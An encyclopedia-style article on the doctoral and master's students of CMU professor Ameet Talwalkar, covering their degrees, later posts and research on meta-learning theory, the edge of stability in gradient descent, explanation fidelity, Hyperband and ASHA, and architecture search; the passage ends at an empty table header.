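# Ameet Talwalkar's students and the research they carried forward

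## The students, their degrees and their later posts

Ameet Talwalkar is an associate professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program fits a model to data and uses it to make predictions, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Talwalkar took his doctorate at New York University and worked at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), before joining CMU. He led the early development of MLlib, the machine learning library of the data-processing system Apache Spark, and co-wrote the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning*. He also co-founded Determined AI, which makes software for training models. According to his CMU faculty profile, *Ameet Talwalkar*, the aim of his work is "democratizing machine learning". He is now also chief scientist at Datadog, which sells software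 for monitoring computer systems.

Seven people from his group finished doctorates at CMU between 2020 and 2026: Liam Li, Gregory Plumb, Joon Sik Kim, Mikhail Khodak, Jeremy Cohen, Valerie Chen and Junhong Shen. Jeffrey Li and Nicholas Roberts often appear alongside them, but they were master's students at CMU and earned their doctorates at other universities under other advisers. The nine students' work ranged from theorems about learning algorithms to studies of programmers at work.

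### The fields they worked in

Many of these models are neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the training data. The basic procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The step size governs how far each move goes. It is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training begins.

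Automated machine learning (AutoML) covers methods that choose a model, its design or its settings by algorithm instead of by hand. Liam Li explained the problem to lay listeners in the Databricks podcast *Data Brew Season 2 Episode 4*. He defines hyperparameters broadly, to include nearly every choice a modeller makes, even the type of model. The brute-force ways of choosing are grid search, which tries evenly spaced values, and random search, which draws values from a range. Bayesian optimization keeps a running estimate of how well different settings would do and uses it to pick the next one to try. Hyperband, Li's best-known method, draws settings at random and saves computing time by stopping weak candidates early.

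Neural architecture search automatically looks for a good layout for a neural network, such as how many layers it has and how wide each one is. In an interview with Databricks soon after his 2020 doctorate, Li described it as hyperparameter tuning over a specialized but very large set of choices, with quadrillions of possible layouts in the research of the time. The first methods, many of them from Google, used thousands of GPU-days per search (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), which was more than a university laboratory could manage. By the time of the interview, newer methods needed about one GPU-day. That reduction explains why the word "efficient" appears so often in the titles of the group's papers.

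Khodak's subject was meta-learning, which uses many related tasks to learn how to learn the next one faster. A phone keyboard is a convenient example. Each owner's typing is a small learning task of its own, and a model that has seen thousands of owners can give a new one a much better starting point than random weights. Khodak's theory judges such methods by their regret. Suppose a learner has to choose weights w_t in each of T rounds, and sees the loss function ℓ_t for that round only after choosing. Its regret is

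R_T = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min_w Σ ℓ_t(w), with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

Regret, R_T, is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Meta-learning aims to use experience with earlier tasks to lower regret on later ones, and to lower it more when the tasks are similar. On his current faculty page, *Misha Khodak*, Khodak describes a second strand of research, on algorithms that use learned predictions about a problem and run faster or perform better when those predictions are good.

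Cohen studied how gradient descent and related optimization methods behave during training. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the training loss at the current weights, or formally the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If training is pictured as a walk downhill, high sharpness means that the walker is in a valley with steep sides in at least one direction, where a long step may land higher up the opposite slope. Cohen measured how sharpness changes over real training runs, and the results contradicted several textbook assumptions.

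Plumb, Kim and, in her earlier work, Chen worked on explanations of models. A network with millions of weights gives a prediction without reasons, and researchers have proposed many ways to supply them. A local explanation is a simple account of how a model behaves near one input. For one loan applicant, it might be that a slightly higher income would raise the score and a slightly larger debt would lower it. A saliency method marks the parts of an input said to drive a prediction, usually as a heat map over an image. Neither has much value unless someone can use it, so the group increasingly designed its tests around use cases, which are specific tasks that an explanation is meant to help a person do better.

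Chen later turned from explanations to programming assistants and how people work with them. Researchers can study that question through laboratory studies or field data, which are records of people using a system in their ordinary work. Field data show what people do when nobody has set them a task, but researchers have much less control over the conditions.

Shen began in architecture search and moved to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Shen asked how well such models work on data unlike anything in their training, such as the output of a physics simulation. A fair test requires a supervised baseline, a model trained only on the labelled data for the task at hand. Without this comparison, a foundation model can look impressive on a task that a small, purpose-built network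 would have done as well.

### Degrees, advisers and posts

| Student | Doctorate | Adviser or advisers | Thesis | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liam Li | CMU, 2020 | Talwalkar | *Towards Efficient Automated Machine Learning* | Determined AI until 2024; Pokee AI from 2025 |
| Gregory Plumb | CMU, 2022 | Talwalkar | *Towards an Application-Based Pipeline for Explainability* | Inpleo, April 2023 to July 2024 |
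| Joon Sik Kim | CMU, 2023 | Talwalkar | *Methods and Applications of Explainable Machine Learning* | DynamoAI from September 2023 |
| Mikhail Khodak | CMU, 2024 | Nina Balcan and Talwalkar | — | Princeton, then University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Jeremy Cohen | CMU, 2024 | Zico Kolter and Talwalkar | *The Dynamics of Optimization in Deep Learning* | Flatiron Institute from August 2024 |
| Valerie Chen | CMU, 2026 | Talwalkar | *Designing AI Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* | — |
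| Junhong Shen | CMU, 2026 | Talwalkar | *Navigating Through Heterogeneous Data* | — |
| Jeffrey Li | University of Washington, 2026 | Ludwig Schmidt and Alexander Ratner | *Systematic Explorations for Data-Efficient LLM Training* | — |
| Nicholas Roberts | University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | Frederic Sala | *The Science of Foundation Models for Science* | — |

Liam Li studied applied mathematics and worked in economic consulting and finance before applying to UCLA for a master's degree, which the data jobs he wanted required. Talwalkar, then at UCLA, saw the application and asked whether he would rather do a doctorate. Li finished the doctorate at CMU and went straight to Determined AI, his adviser's company, where he worked on many of the same problems to develop a product. His homepage lists that job from 2020 to 2024, followed by a short period at the start-up Fastino AI and then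 a research post at Pokee AI, which builds software agents for office workflows. According to a brief biography at SubjectToClimate, his research has been cited more than 5,000 times and Hyperband is his most notable contribution.

Kim (2024) lists Talwalkar as his only doctoral adviser on a CV that also records his move to DynamoAI in San Francisco. Plumb and Shen's link to Talwalkar is known from shared work. Plumb names no adviser on his résumé, but Talwalkar co-authored all ten papers on it, published from 2018 to 2023. At Inpleo, Plumb applied transformers, the type of network that underlies today's language models, to document processing. Shen published repeatedly with Talwalkar, and the two supervised three younger students with Khodak.

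Khodak's degree was in computer science, from a different department than the others'. *Mikhail Khodak*, from his time as a Facebook fellow in 2021, lists his advisers as Talwalkar and Balcan, a theorist of machine learning and algorithms. Talwalkar co-wrote 15 of the 26 refereed conference papers on Khodak's 2024 CV, and Balcan also co-wrote eight of those 15. The papers with both advisers are mostly theory, including guarantees for meta-learning and tuning with provable bounds. Those with Talwalkar but not Balcan lean towards architecture search and benchmarks. After his degree, Khodak spent a year as a fellow at Princeton. He is now an assistant professor at Wisconsin–Madison, where he has taken up specialized foundation models and the use of AI tools in scientific computing.

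Khodak was also something like a second supervisor in the group. He lists six people whom he mentored with Talwalkar between 2019 and 2024. Four had gone on to doctoral programmes when he wrote the list: Jeffrey Li to Washington, Renbo Tu to Toronto, and Roberts and Samuel Guo to Wisconsin. Khodak as well as Talwalkar therefore shaped how the group's ideas spread, particularly those on architecture search.

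Cohen also had a second adviser, Kolter, a CMU professor known for work on making models robust to small malicious changes in their inputs. Cohen's first well-known paper, in 2019, was on that subject. He later studied optimization and continued that research at the Flatiron Institute in New York, the research arm of the Simons Foundation, a private foundation. The foundation's *Jeremy Cohen, Ph.D* describes his current work in almost the same words as his thesis title.

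While finishing her doctorate, Chen also spent time at OpenHands, a project that builds AI agents for programming, with the CMU language researcher Graham Neubig. She had already collaborated with companies in her research, including JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and the bank BNY Mellon.

Khodak and Cohen, the two who wrote most about theory and measurement, stayed in research institutions, while Liam Li, Plumb and Kim, who worked on tools and explanations, joined companies. Five people are too few to draw much from this. Li continued his research after leaving the university and, while still at Determined AI, co-wrote a 2023 paper with Shen, Khodak and Talwalkar on adapting foundation models to new kinds of data.

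### The two master's students

Jeffrey Li and Roberts published with Talwalkar, and their CMU papers are part of his group's output, but their doctorates are not. They differ a good deal in how much of their earlier work they carried into their later work.

Jeffrey Li took his master's degree in December 2019. On his homepage, *Jeffrey W. Li*, he credits Talwalkar with advising him and introducing him to machine learning research. His papers from those years concern private meta-learning, in which the method must not leak any one person's data, and the theory of local explanations. Neither subject appears in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Systematic Explorations for Data-Efficient LLM Training* (2026). The thesis covers how to filter web text for training large language models (LLMs), how to keep a model up to date as the world changes, and how to manage with fewer hand-made labels.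 Its only visible link to his time at CMU is a preference for benchmarks that test many strategies under the same conditions, which many researchers share. Talwalkar probably influenced him mainly as a first teacher.

The evidence is more direct for Roberts. He was a master's student in CMU's Machine Learning Department, and ACMI Lab's *nick roberts* lists him in the lab of Zachary Lipton, another CMU professor, and gives his interests as machine translation, security and architecture search. Khodak says that he and Talwalkar mentored Roberts in 2020 and 2021. In the acknowledgments of his Wisconsin dissertation, *The Science of Foundation Models for Science*, Roberts (2026) thanks Talwalkar and Lipton "for shaping my early research vision". He separately thanks Khodak as a mentor during his master's degree, and as both a mentor and a friend after Khodak joined the Wisconsin faculty.

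The dissertation itself supports the thanks in its acknowledgments, since three of its chapters come from papers that Roberts wrote with Talwalkar and Khodak. One introduces a new family of operations for neural networks, another a benchmark for architecture search, and the last reports on an AutoML competition. Together they take up 82 of about 313 pages of main text and most of the part on adapting models to scientific fields. Two of the three papers date from 2022, after Roberts had moved to Wisconsin, so the collaboration continued after the degree. Roberts also uses architecture search in a chapter written without Talwalkar, on splicing together language models of different designs, and compares several search methods there.

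During his master's degree at CMU, Roberts worked on a project with Tri Dao, who was then at Stanford. Dao knew Sala, who became Roberts's doctoral adviser, from Stanford, and Roberts says this is partly why he ended up in Sala's laboratory.

The opening chapters of Roberts's dissertation concern scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training data. He traces his interest in them to an internship at Meta and to his host there, Dieuwke Hupkes, and calls it a central pillar of the thesis.

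## Theory and measurement of how learning algorithms behave

In much of his theory, when a measure of how poorly an algorithm performs is hard to work with directly, Khodak finds a simpler formula that is never smaller than that measure, then learns settings that keep the formula small. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar applied this approach in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019) to the regret of gradient descent over a series of related tasks, such as the phone keyboards described earlier.

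### Learning where to start

Suppose that a task lasts m steps. The learner starts at weights w_1, the best fixed weights in hindsight are w*, and D is the distance between the two. At step i the learner sees a gradient g_i, of length at most G, and moves to w_{i+1} = w_i − ηg_i, where η is the step size. Expanding the square gives

‖w_{i+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_i − w*‖² − 2η g_i·(w_i − w*) + η²‖g_i‖².

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms), g_i·(w_i − w*) is at least as large as the learner's excess loss at that step. Adding up all m steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

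regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²m/2.

A larger step size shrinks the first term and swells the second. They balance at η = D/(G√m), where the bound equals DG√m. Take G = 1 and m = 100. From a distance of 10, the best step size is 1 and the bound is 50 + 50 = 100. From a distance of 1, the best step size is 0.1 and the bound is 5 + 5 = 10. The step size has to shrink along with the distance: with η still at 1, the closer start would only bring the bound down to 50.5. (Khodak and colleagues use a slightly looser version, with ηG²m as the second term. This multiplies the minimum by √2 and divides the best step size by √2, but the argument stays the same.)

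The bound depends on the squared distance from the starting point to each task's best weights, so the single starting point that minimizes the average bound is the mean of those weights. If V² is the average squared distance to that mean, then with a well-chosen step size the bound on average regret is VG√m. After each task, the method moves the starting point to the mean of the best weights so far, while a second online learner adjusts the step size. Neither adjustment requires knowing in advance how similar the tasks are. For a fixed V, the method's average regret approaches the order of V√m, and the excess shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks.

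An earlier analysis by Khodak and his advisers depended on the largest distance between any two tasks' best weights, which made it sensitive to outliers. If 99 of 100 tasks have the same best weights and the other task's best weights are 10 units away, the largest distance is 10 but V is only about 1.

The theorem assumes convex losses, bounded gradients and access to each task's best weights once the task is over. Those weights are rarely available in practice, but the learner can use its own final weights instead, which adds a small extra term and requires a further condition on the loss. Convexity is the bigger obstacle because the losses of neural networks are not convex. The theory can still suggest a method for neural networks, but only experiments can show whether it works.

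Khodak and colleagues derived a rule that gives every weight its own step size, larger for weights that usually end up far from the starting point. Adding the rule to Reptile, an existing meta-learning method, gave mixed results on image classification with one labelled example per class. Accuracy on the Mini-ImageNet benchmark rose from 49.97% to 50.73%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, it fell from 89.43% to 86.67%, and recovered to 89.66% only when the step sizes kept adapting during the new task. The rule was more clearly useful in next-character prediction across about a thousand separate users, where it removed the need to tune a step size when personalizing the model.

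### From regret to running time

The method also applies to quantities other than regret, such as an algorithm's running time. A binary search through a sorted list of n items takes about log n steps, but a search that begins from a guess can finish in about 2 log e steps if the guess is e places off. Computer scientists have designed many such "algorithms with predictions", usually without saying where the predictions come from. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (Khodak, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2022) shows how to learn them in two steps: bound the running time, or whatever else is being minimized, by a simple measure of the prediction's error, then run a standard online learner on that measure.

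Their leading example is matching, such as pairing workers with jobs at the lowest total cost. The standard Hungarian algorithm keeps a list of n prices, one for each worker and job, and adjusts them until it reaches an optimal pairing. Its running time grows with the total gap between the starting prices and the final ones. Gradient descent on that gap has regret of at most Cn√(2T) over T problems, where C limits the size of the costs, so the average regret per problem shrinks as 1/√T. This setting is easier than meta-learning in one respect, because every run of the algorithm produces the correct prices as a by-product. For problems drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the method also needs roughly n times fewer samples than the previous best.

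The guarantee assumes that the graph of possible pairings stays fixed and that the costs are bounded. It compares the learner with the best single list of prices, which may be poor if the problems vary a lot, so the paper also gives versions that predict from each problem's features. The guarantee applies to the upper bound on running time, so the learner may converge to a prediction that doesn't give the shortest actual running time.

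Some algorithms also require a setting for how much to rely on a prediction. In one scheduling problem, this setting is a parameter λ that ranges from 0, for full reliance, to 1, where the schedule's objective value is at most twice the optimum however bad the prediction is. Khodak and colleagues show that an online learner can set λ as well, with regret of order √(T log T), if the average prediction error has a known upper bound.

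Scientific computing offers a harder case, because the learner gets much less feedback. Simulating heat flow, for example, means solving a long series of related linear systems Ax = b. Successive over-relaxation, a classic solver, corrects a trial solution at each iteration, and a parameter ω between 0 and 2 strongly affects how many iterations it needs. In *Learning to Relax*, Khodak, Chow and colleagues (2023) presented a learner that chooses ω for each system using only the iteration counts from earlier ones, without knowing what the counts would have been for other values of ω. Its regret against the best fixed ω grows no faster than about T^(2/3), where T is the number of systems.

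Here too, the comparison is with an upper bound on the iteration count. The proof assumes that the matrices are symmetric and positive-definite, with an ordering of their entries that is common in analyses of this solver, and that the solver runs long enough for its long-run convergence rate to describe its progress. The result does not depend on the dimension of the system, which is valuable when a system has 100,000 unknowns, but it does depend on the number of systems. In what the paper calls a somewhat easy case, the learner needs about 73,000 systems before the guaranteed average excess falls to log(1/ε) iterations, or about 18 for a tolerance ε of 10⁻⁸.

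With random right-hand sides b, Khodak and colleagues could bound the true iteration count instead of the surrogate, but the constants became much worse. They also studied systems that differ only by a known shift along the diagonal, where the learner can pick a different ω for each one. Two algorithms approach the best choice for every system, and in tests the one with the weaker guarantee seemed to approach it much faster. Such guarantees establish that learning will eventually work, but they are a poor guide to which method to use. The researchers did not aim to beat the best existing solvers.

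### The edge of stability

Cohen worked in the opposite direction, measuring what gradient descent does and leaving the theory for later. The textbook account of the step size comes from a one-dimensional quadratic, f(x) = ½ax², whose curvature is a. Its gradient is ax, so each step of gradient descent gives

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηax_t = (1 − ηa)x_t.

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, but its distance from the minimum halves at each step. At 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as when it began. A quadratic in many dimensions splits into separate one-dimensional problems, so the sharpness, which is the curvature of the steepest one, determines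 whether the run diverges.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training can succeed with sharpness at or just above 2/η, contrary to what the quadratic suggests. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which makes 2/η equal to 200. Once the sharpness had climbed to 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as the quadratic predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But the run did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run while fluctuating in the short run.

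In another run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped near the new threshold, which is good evidence that the step size had been limiting it. The pattern recurred across eleven small architectures, two loss functions and a small language model, among other tests. However, sharpness usually drops at the end of training with the common cross-entropy loss, and very wide or shallow networks sharpen less.

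Training with a step size small enough to avoid the edge is possible but very slow. In VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were close to infinitesimal. Staying below the threshold throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329. Many convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays under 2/η or that the loss falls at every step, and neither assumption holds in runs at the edge.

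### Does it hold outside full-batch training?

Cohen's runs used full-batch training, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. Hardly anyone trains this way, an objection Cohen and colleagues raised themselves. In practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Under SGD the sharpness did not always settle at any fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches both kept it lower.

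Most large models also use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the size of recent gradients. Cohen and a new set of co-authors studied these optimizers in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022). They found that training levels off in preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after the same rescaling. For Adam at its usual settings, this settles near 38/η, though ordinary sharpness can keep rising. The higher threshold comes from momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the formula as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ sets the amount carried over, and β₁ = 0.9 yields 38/η. The 2022 experiments were still full-batch, so they answer only half of the objection.

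Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, addressed the other half. Each step of SGD responds to the loss on one batch, so they measured curvature there. Their "batch sharpness" is

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B, and E averages over batches. In their image-classification runs this quantity rose to 2/η and stayed there, while the full-batch sharpness levelled off lower, and lower still for smaller batches. SGD jitters anyway because its gradients are noisy, so levelling off might have meant little. To check, they raised the step size or shrank the batch in mid-run. The loss spiked only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η.

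Later work broadly supports these findings. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the result to SGD with momentum. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives less clear support. With a threshold of 200 and batches of 100, batch sharpness reached about 183, while full-batch sharpness was about 200, compared with 208 for full-batch training. These numbers fit a mild lowering of full-batch sharpness better than an exact rule for batch sharpness.

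In the largest test so far, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 language model training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation, cancelled any downward curvature, and simulated training at a range of step sizes. In a typical case the simulation stayed bounded at the step size in use and diverged at 1.2 times that value, which puts the run at the edge of stability.

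The edge was common but not universal. It disappeared when the step size became small enough, as often happens late in training, and when batches were below a critical size. Runs with excessively large step sizes went well past the edge and ended with worse losses. Cai and colleagues also found slight downward curvature throughout, which alone makes the quadratic approximation diverge at any step size. Their definition of the edge reduces to Cohen's in the full-batch case, whereas they say batch sharpness does not. So the edge does occur in realistic training, with these exceptions, but researchers have not agreed on the right quantity to measure.

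### Why training survives

Cohen's original measurements left open why gradient descent does not simply diverge. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built an answer on earlier work by Alex Damian and others. Suppose that the weights are swinging along the steepest direction u around a central point w, and are currently a distance x from it. With S(w) for the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

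∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term produces the swing. The last term comes from the loss's third derivatives, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Because x is squared, this term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so following the negative gradient always lowers the sharpness. Small swings lower it only a little, but large ones quickly bring it below 2/η, and the swings then die away.

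Predicting each swing is hopeless when several directions are unstable at once, so Cohen and colleagues averaged over them. The middle term cancels, since x averages to zero, and the smoothed path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². They find σ² by requiring the downward push on sharpness to cancel its natural rise exactly, so that it stays at 2/η. The resulting "central flow" stayed close to the real weights over long runs on several kinds of network and correctly predicted the size of the swings. The same analysis of RMSProp, a relative of Adam, indicates that it steers towards flatter regions where it can take larger steps.

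The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is those numerical matches. It covers only full-batch training, and it assumes that sharpness tends to rise, which the paper doesn't explain. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) narrows down when sharpness rises. The sharpness at which training would settle has to be higher than the initial sharpness, and the step size has to leave room for an increase.

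### What a faithful explanation guarantees

Jeffrey Li's main theoretical paper from his time with Talwalkar concerns explanations, and it has the same ingredients as Khodak's work: a measurable quantity and a bound built from it. Let f be a complicated model and g_x a simple function, often linear, that serves as its explanation near an input x. The usual measure of how well g_x matches f is neighbourhood fidelity,

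NF = E_x E_{x′ near x} [(f(x′) − g_x(x′))²].

The metric is an error despite its name, so lower is better. If f(x) = x² and the explanation at x = 1 is the tangent line 2x − 1, the squared error is 0.0001 at x = 1.1 but 1 at x = 2. Almost any smooth model therefore looks easy to explain if the neighbourhood is narrow enough.

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) swaps the roles of the two points. Its mirrored measure averages (f(x) − g_{x′}(x))², which tests explanations made at nearby points x′ on a real input x. For a loan model, the mirrored measure scores explanations on actual applicants, while the ordinary measure might score them on invented applicants with impossible combinations of income and debt.

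The paper proves two bounds. The first limits a model's expected error on new data by a combination of its training error, its mirrored fidelity on new and training data, and a complexity term. The second limits the mirrored fidelity of explanations on new data by their mirrored fidelity on the data used to fit them, plus a complexity term. The second bound matters for methods such as Plumb's MAPLE, which fits all its explanations to one shared sample and could overfit it.

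In both bounds, the complexity term depends on how much the neighbourhoods overlap. For m data points, it includes a factor ρ that ranges from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to √m, when none overlap. The rest of the term typically shrinks as 1/√m, so without overlap, adding data does not reduce the term and the bound is useless. Wider neighbourhoods lower ρ but are harder for a simple function to fit. On several small tabular datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 without a sharp rise in the fidelity error. They warn that neighbourhoods in high-dimensional data such as images may hardly overlap. The bounds also apply only to averages, not to the explanation that any particular applicant receives.

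None of this shows that an explanation helps anyone. Every term compares the outputs of functions or measures how flexible they are, and none measures people's decisions. A linear explanation with 500 coefficients can be almost perfectly faithful and still be unreadable to a loan officer. A short one might not help either, if the officer needs to know whether the model has learned from a faulty record and the explanation only describes how the score responds to income. The same limit applies to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which proves that local explanations have on average no more error than global ones of the same complexity. Plumb, Kim and Chen went on to run use-case tests, which address whether people do better with an explanation.

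## Benchmarks and controlled comparisons in automated machine learning

To learn which tuning method works best in practice, researchers have to run the competing methods on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. Much of Liam Li's doctoral work consists of such comparisons. It started with hyperparameter tuning and the observation that a bad setting usually looks bad long before training ends.

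### Hyperband and its parallel version

Hyperband's basic routine, successive halving, trains many randomly drawn settings briefly, keeps the most promising, trains those for longer, and repeats. By default, Hyperband keeps a third of the settings each round rather than half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) illustrated this in *Hyperband* by tuning a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. One unit of training was a full pass over the data, and no setting could have more than 81 units. The most aggressive run of successive halving, or "bracket", trains 81 settings for 1 unit each, the best 27 for 3, the best 9 for 9, the best 3 for 27 and the last one for 81. The bracket takes 405 units if every round restarts from scratch (81 per round), or 297 if training resumes from saved weights. Training all 81 settings in full would take 6,561.

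The first cut may eliminate a good setting. A setting with a small step size may learn slowly and still end up best, but it will look poor after one unit. Training each setting for longer before the first cut protects slow starters, but leaves room for fewer settings. The right balance depends on how quickly good and bad settings separate, which nobody knows in advance, so Hyperband runs several brackets with different balances. In the example, the other four start with 27 settings at 3 units each, 9 at 9, 6 at 27 and 5 at 81, which is ordinary random search. All five brackets together try 128 settings and use 1,701 units, as much as 21 full training runs. The second most aggressive bracket did best on the digits, and Hyperband did nearly as well.

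Li and colleagues compared Hyperband with Bayesian optimization on three image datasets, giving each method enough computing for 50 full training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Hyperband was more than ten times faster than its competitors. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian methods kept up, and one that also stopped weak candidates early beat Hyperband. Repeating only the most aggressive bracket did better than full Hyperband on all three datasets, so these tasks did not need the safeguard of the more cautious brackets.

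Successive halving is hard to run in parallel because it must wait for the slowest setting in a round to finish before it can pick the best third. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) removed this wait in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*. Their method, ASHA (asynchronous successive halving), promotes a setting as soon as it ranks in the top third of those that have finished the round so far. If no setting qualifies, the free machine starts a new random one in the first round. Some promotions are mistakes, because settings that finish later can push a promoted one out of the top third. Li and colleagues expect roughly √n mistakes among n settings in the first round, so the proportion falls from about 10% with 100 settings to 1% with 10,000.

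Suppose nine machines share a bracket in which each model trains for at most 9 units. ASHA can deliver a fully trained model in 1/9 + 1/3 + 1 = 13/9 of the time one full training run takes. If each machine ran successive halving separately, the first result would take three times as long as a full run. Li and colleagues used ASHA with up to 500 machines and built it into Determined AI's product.

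Two widely used tuning packages, Ray Tune and Optuna, had adopted ASHA by the time the work appeared at a conference in 2020. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, reports that ASHA often does much better than Hyperband or synchronous halving.

### Architecture search against random search

Choosing a network's layout is a hyperparameter problem, so specialized search methods should beat a good general one. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested whether they did. Earlier papers had compared their methods with random search, but one tried only a single random design and another tried only eight on its language task. ASHA, the general method Li and Talwalkar tested, tried more than 300 designs in two GPU-days.

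The language task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Results are measured in perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. ASHA scored 56.4, compared with published scores of 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method, and 55.7 for the stronger DARTS. The random baseline in the DARTS paper scored only 59.4, so most of the apparent advantage of architecture search came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

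Li and Talwalkar also tried random search with weight sharing, in which all candidate designs share one set of weights. Each training step picks a random design and updates only the weights it uses. The shared weights then make it quick to estimate how good any design is, and the researchers retrain the most promising one from scratch. This method scored 55.5, the best result for any architecture search on that benchmark at the time. With different random seeds, however, it scored 56.5, slightly worse than ASHA. On CIFAR-10 its error averaged 2.92% over six runs, compared with 2.78% for DARTS in Li and Talwalkar's own run.

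Differences between runs were thus as large as many of the differences papers had reported between methods. Quick estimates of quality were also unreliable. Among four designs that DARTS produced, the one that performed best after 100 passes over the data came last after 600, which is also a reason for caution about early stopping. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers from leading conferences on new search methods and could reproduce none of them exactly from the published materials, since even those with code lacked the random seeds. A language network designed by hand, with a feature that Li and Talwalkar left out of their own models, scored 54.4, better than any network the searches found.

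### Searching on unfamiliar data

Image classification was a poor test of the benefits of automation, because human experts had already spent years designing networks for it. Talwalkar's students moved to fields where good designs were scarcer. In *Rethinking Neural Operations for Diverse Tasks*, Roberts, Khodak and colleagues (2021) began with the convolution, the main operation in most image networks. A convolution slides a small pattern of weights, the kernel, along the input and applies it at every position. That suits photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the picture, but it need not suit every kind of data. Roberts and colleagues defined a much larger family of operations that includes the convolution, and let training choose among them. On solving differential equations, predicting distances within folded proteins and modelling music, the resulting networks had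 lower error than the standard ones they started from, and often lower than networks that specialists had designed.

*NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, 2021) tested several existing search methods on ten tasks, most of them far from the problems the methods were developed for. Results were inconsistent from task to task and sometimes catastrophically poor. The benchmark also includes precomputed results for 15,625 designs on two of the tasks, so a laboratory without many processors can test a new search method by looking up results.

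Shen's *Efficient Architecture Search for Diverse Tasks* (2022) describes DASH, which narrows the search by keeping an existing convolutional network and changing only the kernel size and dilation of each layer. Dilation is the spacing between the input points that a kernel reads, so a kernel of three points with a dilation of 4 spans nine positions. During the search, each layer computes a weighted mixture of all the options, and training adjusts the mixture together with the network's ordinary weights, using a random part of the data at each step. DASH then keeps the option with the largest weight in each layer, tunes the training settings and retrains the network. The search takes less time than training the network once.

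In a 2023 paper on cross-modal fine-tuning, Shen, Liam Li, Khodak, Talwalkar and others adapted a transformer already trained on text or images to other kinds of data, instead of designing a new network. In the first stage, "align", they train a new input layer until the converted data statistically resemble the data the transformer was trained on. They measure the resemblance by how far the labelled points in one dataset would have to move to match those in the other. In the second stage, "refine", they train the whole network on the task itself. They reported the best results to date on three benchmarks, including NAS-Bench-360, that together contain more than 60 datasets from 12 kinds of data.

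### Do specialized foundation models beat simple ones?

By then other researchers were training foundation models directly on scientific and industrial data, often comparing them only with one another. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), including Shen, Khodak and Talwalkar, tested whether models trained only on the task at hand would do as well. For genomics and satellite images, they built these models with the group's earlier tools, using DASH to adapt ordinary convolutional networks and ASHA to tune their training, a combination they call DASHA.

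For time series they went back to linear autoregression, a century-old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last L values:

x̂_{t+1} = α_0 + α_1x_t + α_2x_{t−1} + … + α_Lx_{t−L+1}.

Standard software for tuning such models usually tries values of L only up to about five. With hourly data, a model that small cannot use the value from the same hour yesterday. The group's version, Auto-AR, allows L up to 512. It uses a statistical test to decide whether to model the values or the changes between them, picks L by a criterion that penalizes extra coefficients, and fits the coefficients on a graphics processor.

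| Field | Tasks | Supervised model | Its average score | Best foundation model in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
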